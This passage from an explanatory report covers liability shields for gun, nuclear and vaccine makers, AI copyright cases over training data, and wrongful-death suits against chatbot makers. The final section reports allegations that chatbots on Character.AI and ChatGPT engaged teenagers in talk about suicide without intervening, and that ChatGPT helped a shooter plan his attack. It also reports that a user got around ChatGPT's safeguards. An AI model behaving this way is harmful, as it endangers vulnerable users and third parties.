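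The deal hurt only Smith & Wesson, which lost customers to its rivals. A statute would have bound every manufacturer, as the 2009 tobacco law bound Philip Morris's competitors. Other gun makers learned from the boycott that their customers would punish them for negotiating, so they put their effort into lobbying for immunity. More than 30 states passed laws to block suits by their own cities.

### What the 2005 gun law bars and permits

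The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act passed the Senate 65–31 and the House 283–144, and President Bush signed it in October 2005. It bars suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition over harm that results when someone else uses their products unlawfully. It also ordered courts to dismiss pending suits of that kind. A victim can still sue in a few situations:

- The seller supplied a gun to someone it knew or should have known was likely to misuse it, or was negligent because it broke a safety law.
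- The company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, and that violation led to the harm.
- The company broke a contract or warranty.
- The gun was defective and injured someone during normal or foreseeable use. If a person fired it deliberately and the act was a crime, the law blames that person alone.

That last condition can defeat even a claim over an accidental death. In 2001 a 13-year-old Illinois boy removed the magazine from his father's Beretta and, thinking the pistol was unloaded, shot and killed his friend Josh Adames. The family argued that the pistol should have had a device to stop it firing without a magazine. In 2009 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the Act barred the claim, because the boy had chosen to pull the trigger and a juvenile court had found that the shooting was a crime.

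The exception for companies that break sales or marketing laws has proved the widest. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 sued Remington over its advertising under Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. The state's supreme court let the case proceed in 2019, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. New York and several other states have since passed laws written to fit the exception, and a federal appeals court upheld New York's in 2025. The Supreme Court limited this route in June 2025, when it unanimously threw out Mexico's suit against gun makers over weapons that traffickers smuggled to drug cartels. The court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies had helped dealers break the law.

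Congress added almost no safety duties in return for the immunity. The Act requires dealers to supply a lock or other safety device with each handgun, but most large manufacturers had already agreed in 1997 to include locks, and nobody has to use them. Congress excluded guns from the authority of the Consumer Product Safety Commission in the 1970s, so no federal regulator can order a manufacturer to change an unsafe design. In 1991 Congress's audit office estimated that two design changes, a childproof safety and an indicator showing whether a gun was loaded, could together have prevented 31% of accidental gun deaths.

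### How a cap changes spending on safety

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company runs a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. A safety system costing $3 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 2,000. Without a cap on liability, and if the company could pay in full, the system would lower its expected damages from $10 million a year to $5 million, for a net saving of $2 million a year.

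Now suppose that a statute caps damages at $1 billion. The system then lowers the company's expected damages only from $1 million to $0.5 million, so leaving it out saves the company $3 million and adds $0.5 million in expected damages. The public still loses an extra $5 million a year on average. The same thing happens without a statute if the company has only $1 billion, because larger damages would bankrupt it.

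Mandatory insurance helps only if it covers the harm above the cap. If the law requires $1 billion of cover, making the plant safer cuts the company's premium by only about $0.5 million. If the law requires cover for the full $10 billion, the cut is about $5 million. The insurer must also be able to check whether the safety system is in place. A regulator can achieve the same result through inspections. If it has a 50% chance each year of finding that the system is missing and fines the company $8 million when it does, the expected fine is $4 million a year.

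| Rule | What the company saves each year by installing the system | Does it pay $3 million to install it? |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $5 million | Yes |
| $1 billion cap | $0.5 million | No |
| $1 billion cap, with insurance up to the cap | $0.5 million | No |
| Insurance for the full $10 billion, priced by risk | $5 million | Yes |
| $1 billion cap, with inspections and fines | $4.5 million | Yes |

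Price-Anderson combines several of these remedies. Each owner's coverage is limited, but an accident at one plant could cost every other owner up to $166 million per reactor, so owners have a reason to police one another. In 1979, after Three Mile Island, the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every American nuclear plant. Federal inspectors also work at each site. In the example, if other companies had to pay the remaining $9 billion, the safety system would together save them $4.5 million a year, enough to make it worth their while to press for it.

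The vaccine tax, by contrast, is the same for a vaccine that injures one person in a million as for one that injures ten in a million, so the fund gives manufacturers no financial reason to choose a safer design. Instead, the FDA oversees safety by approving each vaccine, and it can test batches before sale. Gun makers have neither mandatory insurance nor a safety regulator, so the threat of lawsuits was the main outside pressure on their designs until Congress removed much of that threat.

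### What the public got in return

Nuclear companies and vaccine makers could credibly refuse to supply something the government badly wanted. Even so, in both cases the public got a fund that often pays without proof of fault, plus duties that outsiders can check. Gun makers could make no such threat, but they were already winning most of the suits brought by cities and had enough votes in Congress to get protection from lawsuits without giving the public anything comparable in return. Victims whose cases fall outside the law's exceptions get nothing from the companies.

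The comparison makes the nuclear and vaccine statutes look slightly better than they are, since inspection and approval come mainly from other laws. But because those laws already existed, Congress could limit lawsuits in those industries with less harm to safety.

| Statute | What the companies gave | What they got | Did it last? | Did it make anything safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Insurance, and a promise to pay for one another's accidents | A cap, now about $16.3 billion per accident | Yes, and Congress has extended it to 2065 | Somewhat, by giving owners a stake in one another's safety |
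| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, 1986 | A tax on each dose, and record-keeping | An end to suits over design, and few suits of any kind | Yes, but the health secretary can change what it covers | Yes, through reporting duties and by keeping vaccines on the market |
| Smith & Wesson's agreement, 2000 | Locks, research and limits on dealers | An end to some suits, and a boycott | No, the government never enforced it | Barely, through locks on one company's guns |
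| Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, 2005 | Almost nothing | Immunity from most suits over criminal misuse | Yes, though some states have found a way around part of it | No, apart from a lock with each handgun |

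## AI and copyright: training data in the courts and in legislatures

AI companies train their models on copies of books, articles, songs and pictures, and they have paid for few of them. The owners of those works have filed dozens of lawsuits. The companies have mostly fought the suits while asking governments to confirm that training needs no permission. Makers of earlier copying technology also had to choose between the courts and Congress.

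### Video recorders, digital tape and Napster

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony. It held that recording a program to watch later was fair use, and that a company could sell a copying machine with substantial lawful uses. The studios also asked Congress for a royalty on recorders and blank tapes but never got one. By the late 1980s they were earning more from home video than from American cinemas, so losing the case did not hurt them.

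Electronics companies negotiated over the next technology, digital audio tape, which could make perfect copies of CDs. Record companies threatened to sue over it, and music publishers did sue Sony in 1990. The two industries agreed on terms that Congress enacted as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Manufacturers had to build in a system that blocked copies of copies and pay a royalty of 2% on each recorder and 3% on blank media. In return, nobody could sue them or their customers over home taping.

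The Act, which is still in force, does not cover computers. Few people bought digital tape recorders, and by the end of the decade people were copying music on computers instead. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a portable MP3 player also fell outside the Act because it took its files from a computer.

In 1998 telephone companies, online services and copyright owners agreed on a safe harbor, which Congress put into the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A service does not owe damages for what its users post if it cuts off repeat infringers and removes infringing material when the owner complains. Napster, a service for swapping music files, relied unsuccessfully on this safe harbor, the 1992 Act and the *Sony* ruling when record companies sued it in 1999. An appeals court found in 2001 that Napster knew about the copying and could have blocked much of it, and the service shut down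 that July.

In *Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History* (1987), the law professor Jessica Litman offered an explanation for why such bargains age badly, which she developed in her book *Digital Copyright* (2001). She argued that since the early twentieth century, Congress had left much of the drafting of copyright law to the industries with a stake in it. Each group in the negotiations won a narrow exemption that suited its existing business, and copyright owners kept broad rights over everything else. Industries that did not yet exist could not negotiate exemptions, so their activities fell under the broad rights.

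The 1992 Act fits her argument closely, because its drafters described one kind of machine in such detail that the Act did not cover a different kind. The 1998 safe harbor fits less well. It has lasted, probably because it covers storing what other people post, a role that outlived the websites of the time. A statute on AI training could fail as the 1992 Act did if its drafters wrote it around present methods. Chatbots already fetch web pages while answering a question, which involves copying but no training.

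### The fair use test

Training requires copying, which normally needs the owner's permission. AI companies therefore depend on fair use, a doctrine that judges developed and Congress wrote into the Copyright Act of 1976. A judge must consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A "transformative" use, one that adds something new or serves a different purpose, counts in the copier's favor.
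2. The nature of the work. Fiction gets more protection than a factual report.
3. How much of the work the copier took.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value.

Judges weigh the fair use factors together, without a formula, and purpose and market effect usually matter most. AI companies compare themselves to Google, which scanned millions of library books without permission so that people could search them. A federal appeals court in New York approved the scanning in 2015, partly because users saw only snippets that could not replace the books. Copyright owners cite the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Andy Warhol's foundation, which had licensed to a magazine a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol had based on a photograph. The photographer also licensed her pictures to magazines, so the two uses had much the same purpose.

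A copyright owner who registered a work in time does not have to prove any loss to claim damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was willful. A company that copied millions of works therefore risks bankruptcy even if each copy did little harm.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Three authors sued in 2024, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled separately on the scanning and the downloading.

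Alsup found that training was fair use and called it transformative, "spectacularly so". The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. They complained that it would help produce a flood of competing books, but Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with digital ones. But he held that building a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, whatever the company later did with them.

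The next month Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose registered books were in the pirated collections, which came to about 482,000 works. Statutory damages for that many works would have been at least about $360 million, and as much as about $72 billion if the copying was willful. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,100 a book, the largest publicly known copyright settlement.

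Anthropic paid to settle even though it had won on the question that mattered most to its business. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The settlement covered only past conduct and gave Anthropic no license for future training. By settling, Anthropic also gave up the chance of an appeals court ruling that would have bound other judges. The settlement looks modest beside the $13 billion Anthropic had raised from investors that same week, and a jury award of even $10,000 a book would have cost it $4.8 billion.

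### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, also ruled for an AI company but rejected much of Alsup's reasoning. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta over its Llama models, which it had trained partly on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but thought Alsup had paid too little attention to market harm. He objected that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

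Chhabria considered three kinds of market harm. Llama could not reproduce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, so it did not replace the books directly. The plaintiffs had lost the license fees Meta might have paid, but Chhabria held that this loss did not count, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair. Treating the lost fee as proof of unfairness would be circular.

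Chhabria took only the third kind, "market dilution", seriously. A model trained on romance novels could fill the market with cheap romance novels, and readers would buy fewer of the originals even if no passage matched. He thought this would often make training unlawful, and that companies would "generally need to pay". But the plaintiffs had barely argued the point and had offered no useful evidence, so Meta won. Because the case was not a class action, the ruling decided only the thirteen plaintiffs' claims.

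Chhabria acknowledged a weakness in the dilution theory, that no court had ever decided a case on it. Copyright protects an author's words but not a genre, so a human writer who learns the romance formula doesn't infringe the copyrights of earlier romance authors. The theory's appeal comes from scale, because courts weighing fair use consider what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did, and no human imitator could write a thousand novels a week.

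### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence made a search engine that answered legal questions in plain language with passages from court opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with four to six passages labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters.

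Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed the next year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left the fair use question to a jury, but in February 2025 he reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters (Bibas, 2025). He found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes to build a rival product. He also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used its own data that way (Ballard Spahr, 2025). A few months later, Judges Chhabria and Alsup both refused to count lost fees from licensing training data.

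On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling in the first decision by an American appeals court on whether AI training is fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were creative enough to be copyrighted, and that Ross's use was not fair use because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

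### How far the ruling reaches generative models

The decision is narrow on its facts. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's engine was not generative, meaning that it returned only existing text. Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched to it. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes are less creative than the books and articles in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, while most suits over generative models are in California and New York.

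The case could nevertheless hurt the makers of chatbots, because AI companies often argue that training cannot harm a market if the finished product reproduces nothing protected. Ross lost even though its product met that condition. It copied the headnotes only during training, and its customers saw only material from court opinions, which nobody owns.

The more closely a generative product does the same job as the works it was trained on, the more *Ross* will help plaintiffs. A news publisher whose readers now ask a chatbot for the news can draw a stronger comparison to *Ross* than a novelist can. But the publisher also sells facts, which copyright does not protect.

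Interested parties disagree about the ruling along predictable lines. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, gave his view in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, which favors broad fair use, says the court also misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody owns the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. The copyright lawyers in Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* expected litigants to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

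The distinction between generative and other AI may not matter much legally. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) criticized Judge Bibas for drawing it without explaining why it mattered, or how Ross differed from plagiarism checkers and library search tools, which courts had allowed. If the distinction does matter, it could help generative models because they have many more uses than a legal search engine, or hurt them because they can produce text that competes with what they copied.

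### The OpenAI case in New York

The largest pending case combines a dozen suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft. The Authors Guild sued in September 2023 and the New York Times that December, and in April 2025 a judicial panel sent the suits to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers accuse the companies of copying 10.8 million works. If the court counted each one separately, damages at the $750 minimum per work would total $8.1 billion, more than five times what Anthropic paid. The total could be much lower, because the law treats a collection such as a newspaper issue as one work.

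In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. He had not ruled by mid-November. Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on November 6, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). News publishers, music companies and the screenwriters' and actors' unions backed the plaintiffs. Library associations, technology trade groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed OpenAI.

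OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs that it said supported fair use. It included Matthew Sag's brief, which formally supported neither side, and left out the brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wikimedia thinks that the training was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT probably infringes copyright when it fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers.

On September 1, the Trump administration's Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), urging Stein to reject any argument that training on copyrighted text breaks the law. The brief is only advisory and is apparently the government's first in these cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

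The department's main legal argument is that judges must examine each use of a work separately. In its view, training alone cannot replace an article because it shows nothing to the public. If ChatGPT sometimes reproduces an article, the Times can sue over that output, but the department argued that outputs that compete with the Times without resembling its text do no harm that copyright law recognizes. It therefore called Chhabria's dilution theory "deeply flawed". It gave the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. Under Chhabria's logic, it said, she would have owed Hemingway money for everything she published.

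The lawyers also argued that only the largest technology companies could afford to license enough text, so mandatory fees would shut out smaller developers and mostly benefit old media companies. They added that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage to rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property law.

Judges who separate the uses can cite the New York appeals court, which did so when it approved Google's book search. But that court also looked closely at how little text Google's finished product showed, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring what a copy is for. OpenAI copies articles to sell a service that answers questions, so Stein could reasonably treat the training and the service as parts of one purpose, and *Ross* supports that view. The Didion example is also weaker than it looks, because she could not answer millions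 of readers a day.

The brief is not a settled government position either. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it surprised key agencies. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* contrasts the brief with a May 2025 report from the Copyright Office, which had endorsed a version of the dilution theory. Trump dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, a day after it published that report, and she is challenging her removal in court.

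The Times argues that Stein should follow the Supreme Court and the New York appeals court rather than the California rulings, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Even a complete win for OpenAI on training might not end the case. In October 2025, Law360 reported, Stein allowed authors to pursue a claim that OpenAI had downloaded and copied their books. The Justice Department's brief discusses training rather than how companies obtained the works, which was the issue in Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

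The losing side will almost certainly appeal. If the New York appeals court approved OpenAI's training, its ruling would be hard to reconcile with *Ross*, and conflict between appeals courts led the Supreme Court to hear Bayer's Roundup case.

### What companies asked of the White House, and what Congress has done

While defending these suits, the companies asked politicians for help. In February 2025 the White House invited comments on a national AI plan. OpenAI replied in March that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not rely on fair use, the race for AI would effectively be over. Google asked for fair use and exceptions for text and data mining, which it said would spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners.

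The plan that the White House published in July 2025 did not address copyright, though Trump said at its launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they used. In March 2026 the administration stated in recommendations to Congress that training on copyrighted material does not violate the law, but it preferred to leave the question to the courts rather than ask for a statute confirming this. It suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI companies, as long as the law did not say when a license was required. It also asked Congress to protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness.

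The administration's approach is attractive to AI companies because a bill declaring training lawful would meet fierce opposition from publishers, film studios and musicians, and a committee might turn it into a bill requiring payment. Asking for an exception would also weaken the companies' case, since a court could infer that they need one. Bayer ran the same risk with its preemption bills.

Most of the copyright bills before Congress would help owners instead:

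- The TRAIN Act, from Senator Peter Welch, would let an owner use a subpoena to find out whether a developer trained on a particular work.
- The CLEAR Act, from Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis, would require developers to notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let people sue companies that train on their works or personal data without consent.
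- The NO FAKES Act would give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Record companies, actors, YouTube and OpenAI all support it.

Congress has enacted none of these bills. The NO FAKES Act comes closest to the kind of negotiated legislation seen in the older industries, but it does not address payment for training, the subject on which the two sides disagree most.

### Britain's attempt at an exception

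The British government tried twice to legislate and failed both times. In 2022 it announced a copyright exception that would have let anyone mine text and data for any purpose, then dropped it in 2023 after protests from the music industry and others. In December 2024 a new government proposed a compromise that would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner opted out, and would require them to disclose more about their sources.

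More than 11,500 people and organizations responded. Among those who used the online form, 3% supported the government's proposal and 88% wanted developers to obtain a license in every case. Musicians objected that they could not opt out every copy of a song that other people had put online. More than 1,000 of them released an album of recordings of empty studios. Elton John and Paul McCartney also campaigned against the plan.

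In the House of Lords, Beeban Kidron, a film director, led a campaign to amend an unrelated data bill to require AI companies to disclose their training data. The Lords defeated the government repeatedly, but the House of Commons removed the amendment each time. The bill became law in June 2025 with only a promise of a report and an economic assessment. When the report appeared in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

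The British plan's failure partly fits Litman's account. Copyright owners were strong enough to stop a bargain they had not agreed to, and that power is why Congress so often let industries write the terms themselves. But the people who defeated the plan included thousands of individual artists, a group that usually had little say in the history she describes.

### Licensing deals

Companies have also bought permission. OpenAI signed its first large news agreement, with the Associated Press, in July 2023, and later reached deals with the publishers Axel Springer, the Financial Times, Condé Nast and News Corp. The News Corp deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, part of it in credits for using OpenAI's products. Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year, and Amazon reportedly agreed to pay the New York Times $20 million to $25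 million a year. That is more than the $10.8 million the Times spent on its AI lawsuits in 2024.

The book publisher HarperCollins also licensed some nonfiction titles to an AI company that news reports identified as Microsoft. It offered authors $2,500 per title, half of a $5,000 fee for three years' use. In music, Universal and Warner settled with the song generator Udio in late 2025, and Warner also settled with Udio's rival Suno. Each settlement included a license for future products.

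The reported payments to News Corp, Reddit and the Times total about $130 million a year, so Anthropic's settlement equaled more than 11 years of them. Licensing money has gone mainly to owners with large archives or the means to sue. Freelance writers whose articles are on the open web have seldom received offers.

Licensing deals could weaken AI companies' defenses in court. In the *Ross* appeal, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity, joined by the Writers Guild of America West, argued that a market for training licenses already exists and that unlicensed copying destroys it. If courts accept that argument, every license an AI company signs becomes evidence against it in its other cases. The Justice Department anticipated this, pointing out that owners could still sell special access to paywalled or up-to-the-minute material if training were fair use. Some of the news deals pay for such access,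 but the HarperCollins license was for training.

Lawsuits have probably raised the price of licenses, since a publisher that can threaten an $8 billion claim has more bargaining power. But the companies built their products first, training on disputed works for years, and they have earned revenue from the results without having to withdraw a major model. Smaller firms have done worse. Ross had been out of business for five years when it lost its appeal, and Napster shut down within about 18 months of being sued. Whether a company benefits from fighting in court seems to depend less on the strength of its case than on whether it can survive until the ruling.

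### Does any of this make AI safer?

None of the rulings, settlements or licenses requires a developer to test a model, limit what it can do or report an accident. A model trained on licensed books can help someone plan a cyberattack as readily as one trained on pirated books. Payment compensates people for a real loss of income, but it doesn't reduce that risk.

High fees could help or harm safety by reducing the number of developers. At HarperCollins's price, five million books would cost $25 billion, which only a few companies could afford. Bulk prices would surely be lower, and most old books would cost far less. Fewer developers would be easier for a regulator to inspect, but they would face less competition and have more political influence. No legislator has proposed copyright fees as a safety measure.

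The case for disclosure is stronger, because what goes into a model affects what it can do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model still lacked knowledge of the subject after 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such texts, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce its general abilities. An outsider with access to training data could check whether a developer had done such filtering.

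Public data has already led to one safety improvement because outsiders could examine it, which they could not have done with a company's secret dataset. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, an open list of billions of images that developers used to train image generators, and confirmed that more than 1,000 of them showed child sexual abuse. The organization behind the list withdrew it and released a cleaned version the next year.

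Existing disclosure rules require much less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main web domains they copied from, and California's AB 2013 also requires a summary. Such a summary can show copyright owners whether their works are included without showing a safety inspector what the developer removed from the data, or how thoroughly.

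The lawsuits may even have made companies less open about their training data. Meta's paper on its first Llama model, in February 2023, listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its sources. Silverman and two other authors cited that paper when they sued Meta in July. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published later that month, described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. A developer that publishes its sources now gives potential plaintiffs evidence, though competition is also a reason for secrecy.

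| Episode | What the companies gave | What they got | Did it last? | Did it make anything safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sony*, 1984 | Legal fees | Freedom to sell video recorders | Yes | No |
| Audio Home Recording Act, 1992 | Royalties and a limit on copying | An end to suits over home taping | In force, but it missed computers and MP3 players | No |
| Safe harbor for online services, 1998 | A duty to remove infringing material | Protection from damages for what users post | Yes | No |
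| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 2025 | $1.5 billion and the pirated files | An end to claims over past copying, and a ruling that training is fair use | The payment is final in effect, but the ruling binds no other judge | No |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2025 | Legal fees | A win over thirteen authors | Only for those authors | No |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, 2020 to 2026 | The company itself | Nothing | The ruling against Ross stands so far | No |
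| The OpenAI case, since 2023 | Legal fees, and licenses for some publishers | Time to build a business, and the government's support | Undecided | No |
| Britain's training exception, 2022 to 2026 | Lobbying | Nothing | It never became law | No, and the disclosure duty failed with it |

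## AI product liability: suits over harm to users and bills to limit them

Copyright suits can make AI companies pay for their data but have little effect on how chatbots behave, which is what injury suits are about. Since 2024, families have sued chatbot makers over suicides and killings, and several state governments have since sued too. The companies have settled some cases and are fighting others, and OpenAI has backed a bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophes.

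### What an injured person has to prove

In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this failure caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. The trial is mostly about the company's conduct, such as what it knew and how it tested its product.

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff can win without proving that the company was careless. She must prove that the company supplied a product, that the product was defective when it left the company's hands, and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be in the manufacture, the design or the warnings. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or she can show that the design caused the injury, and the company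 must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

If a developer tested a chatbot as thoroughly as any competitor and it still encouraged a user to harm himself, the developer would have a good defense to a negligence claim. Under strict liability, the developer's care would not matter, and the dispute would be over whether the chatbot was defective.

Both theories require proof of causation, which is difficult after a suicide. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act and did not consider the defendant its legal cause, though they have recognized exceptions. The companies can also point to earlier illness or other troubles in the person's life.

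### Service, speech and Section 230

AI companies have three main legal defenses. One is that a chatbot is a service, and strict liability applies only to products. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In May 2026, Google made the related argument that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable target for product liability. It was responding to a father who blames its chatbot for his son's suicide, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

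Older cases support both sides. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to an encyclopedia of mushrooms after readers ate a poisonous one, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, and the judges in the mushroom case suggested that faulty software might be one too. Chatbots resemble both, because they answer questions like an encyclopedia and people also rely on them as tools, like a chart.

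Winning this argument would not end a case, because negligence applies to services too. In the coordinated California suits over social media addiction, the judge held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims go ahead. In March 2026 a jury in one of those cases found Meta and YouTube negligent, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

The companies also argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Courts have rejected suits that blamed songs, films and games for suicides, partly because the threat of damages would discourage artists and publishers. Plaintiffs reply that a chatbot does not intend to express anything, and that many of their complaints are about things that are not speech, such as a missing age check.

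The remaining defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which an online service is not liable as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a site that hosts a user's post, but a chatbot composes its own answers, although it learned from other people's writing. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* says that Section 230 has not been central to injury suits against AI companies. It notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to distance the industry from the law in 2023 Senate testimony, and that Justice Gorsuch suggested the same year that it might not cover AI output. Even where Section 230 applies, it does not block every claim. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by defense lawyers for Mondaq, notes that courts have let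 plaintiffs challenge a platform's own design choices.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology two months earlier.

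In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which requires a judge to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask whether they would justify a claim, so she did not decide what caused Sewell's death.

Conway accepted that Character could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The Associated Press described this as a rejection "at least for now" (*In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments*, The Star, 2025). On the service defense, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that Conway allowed the design claim and refused to treat software as categorically outside product liability. Garcia could claim that the app was defective because, for example, it did not verify users' ages, but not that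 the ideas expressed in the conversations were a defective product.

That distinction may be hard to apply in practice. Garcia's complaint was about what the characters said to her son, and a design that lets a chatbot talk to a child about suicide is harmful only because of what the chatbot says. An appeals court might have drawn the distinction differently, or ruled that chatbot output is speech.

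In January 2026, before any appeals court could rule, Character, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. Galanter's theory of repeat players predicts this choice, though the tobacco companies refused to settle for four decades. Plaintiffs in other cases can still cite Conway's order, but it does not bind other judges.

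Tech Justice Law, a group that represented Garcia, says the judge kept Google in the suit because the family had alleged that the company substantially assisted Character while knowing of the dangers. If other judges agree, people injured by a small company's chatbot may be able to collect from its larger partner.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing his plans with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They claim strict liability and negligence over both ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings, as well as unfair business practices and wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but the company did not end the conversations or alert anyone. They also allege that OpenAI rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o,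 the model he used.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safeguards, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that OpenAI's terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. It also invoked Section 230. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That admission helps the family, because long conversations are an ordinary use of the product.

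No court has ruled on these arguments in the Raines' case. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve California suits against OpenAI early in 2026 and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the group. OpenAI also faces similar claims in federal court, where a judge refused in April to halt a suit brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The judge doubted that the state cases would resolve every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

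Cases in which a user attacks someone else also raise the question of how much the company should have known. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. This resembles the gun makers' argument that a criminal's choice separates them from the harm. But OpenAI's software processes every message, while gun makers can't see how buyers use their guns, so a court could expect more of OpenAI. A duty to act on those messages would also mean more surveillance of other users.

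### What the companies changed, and why

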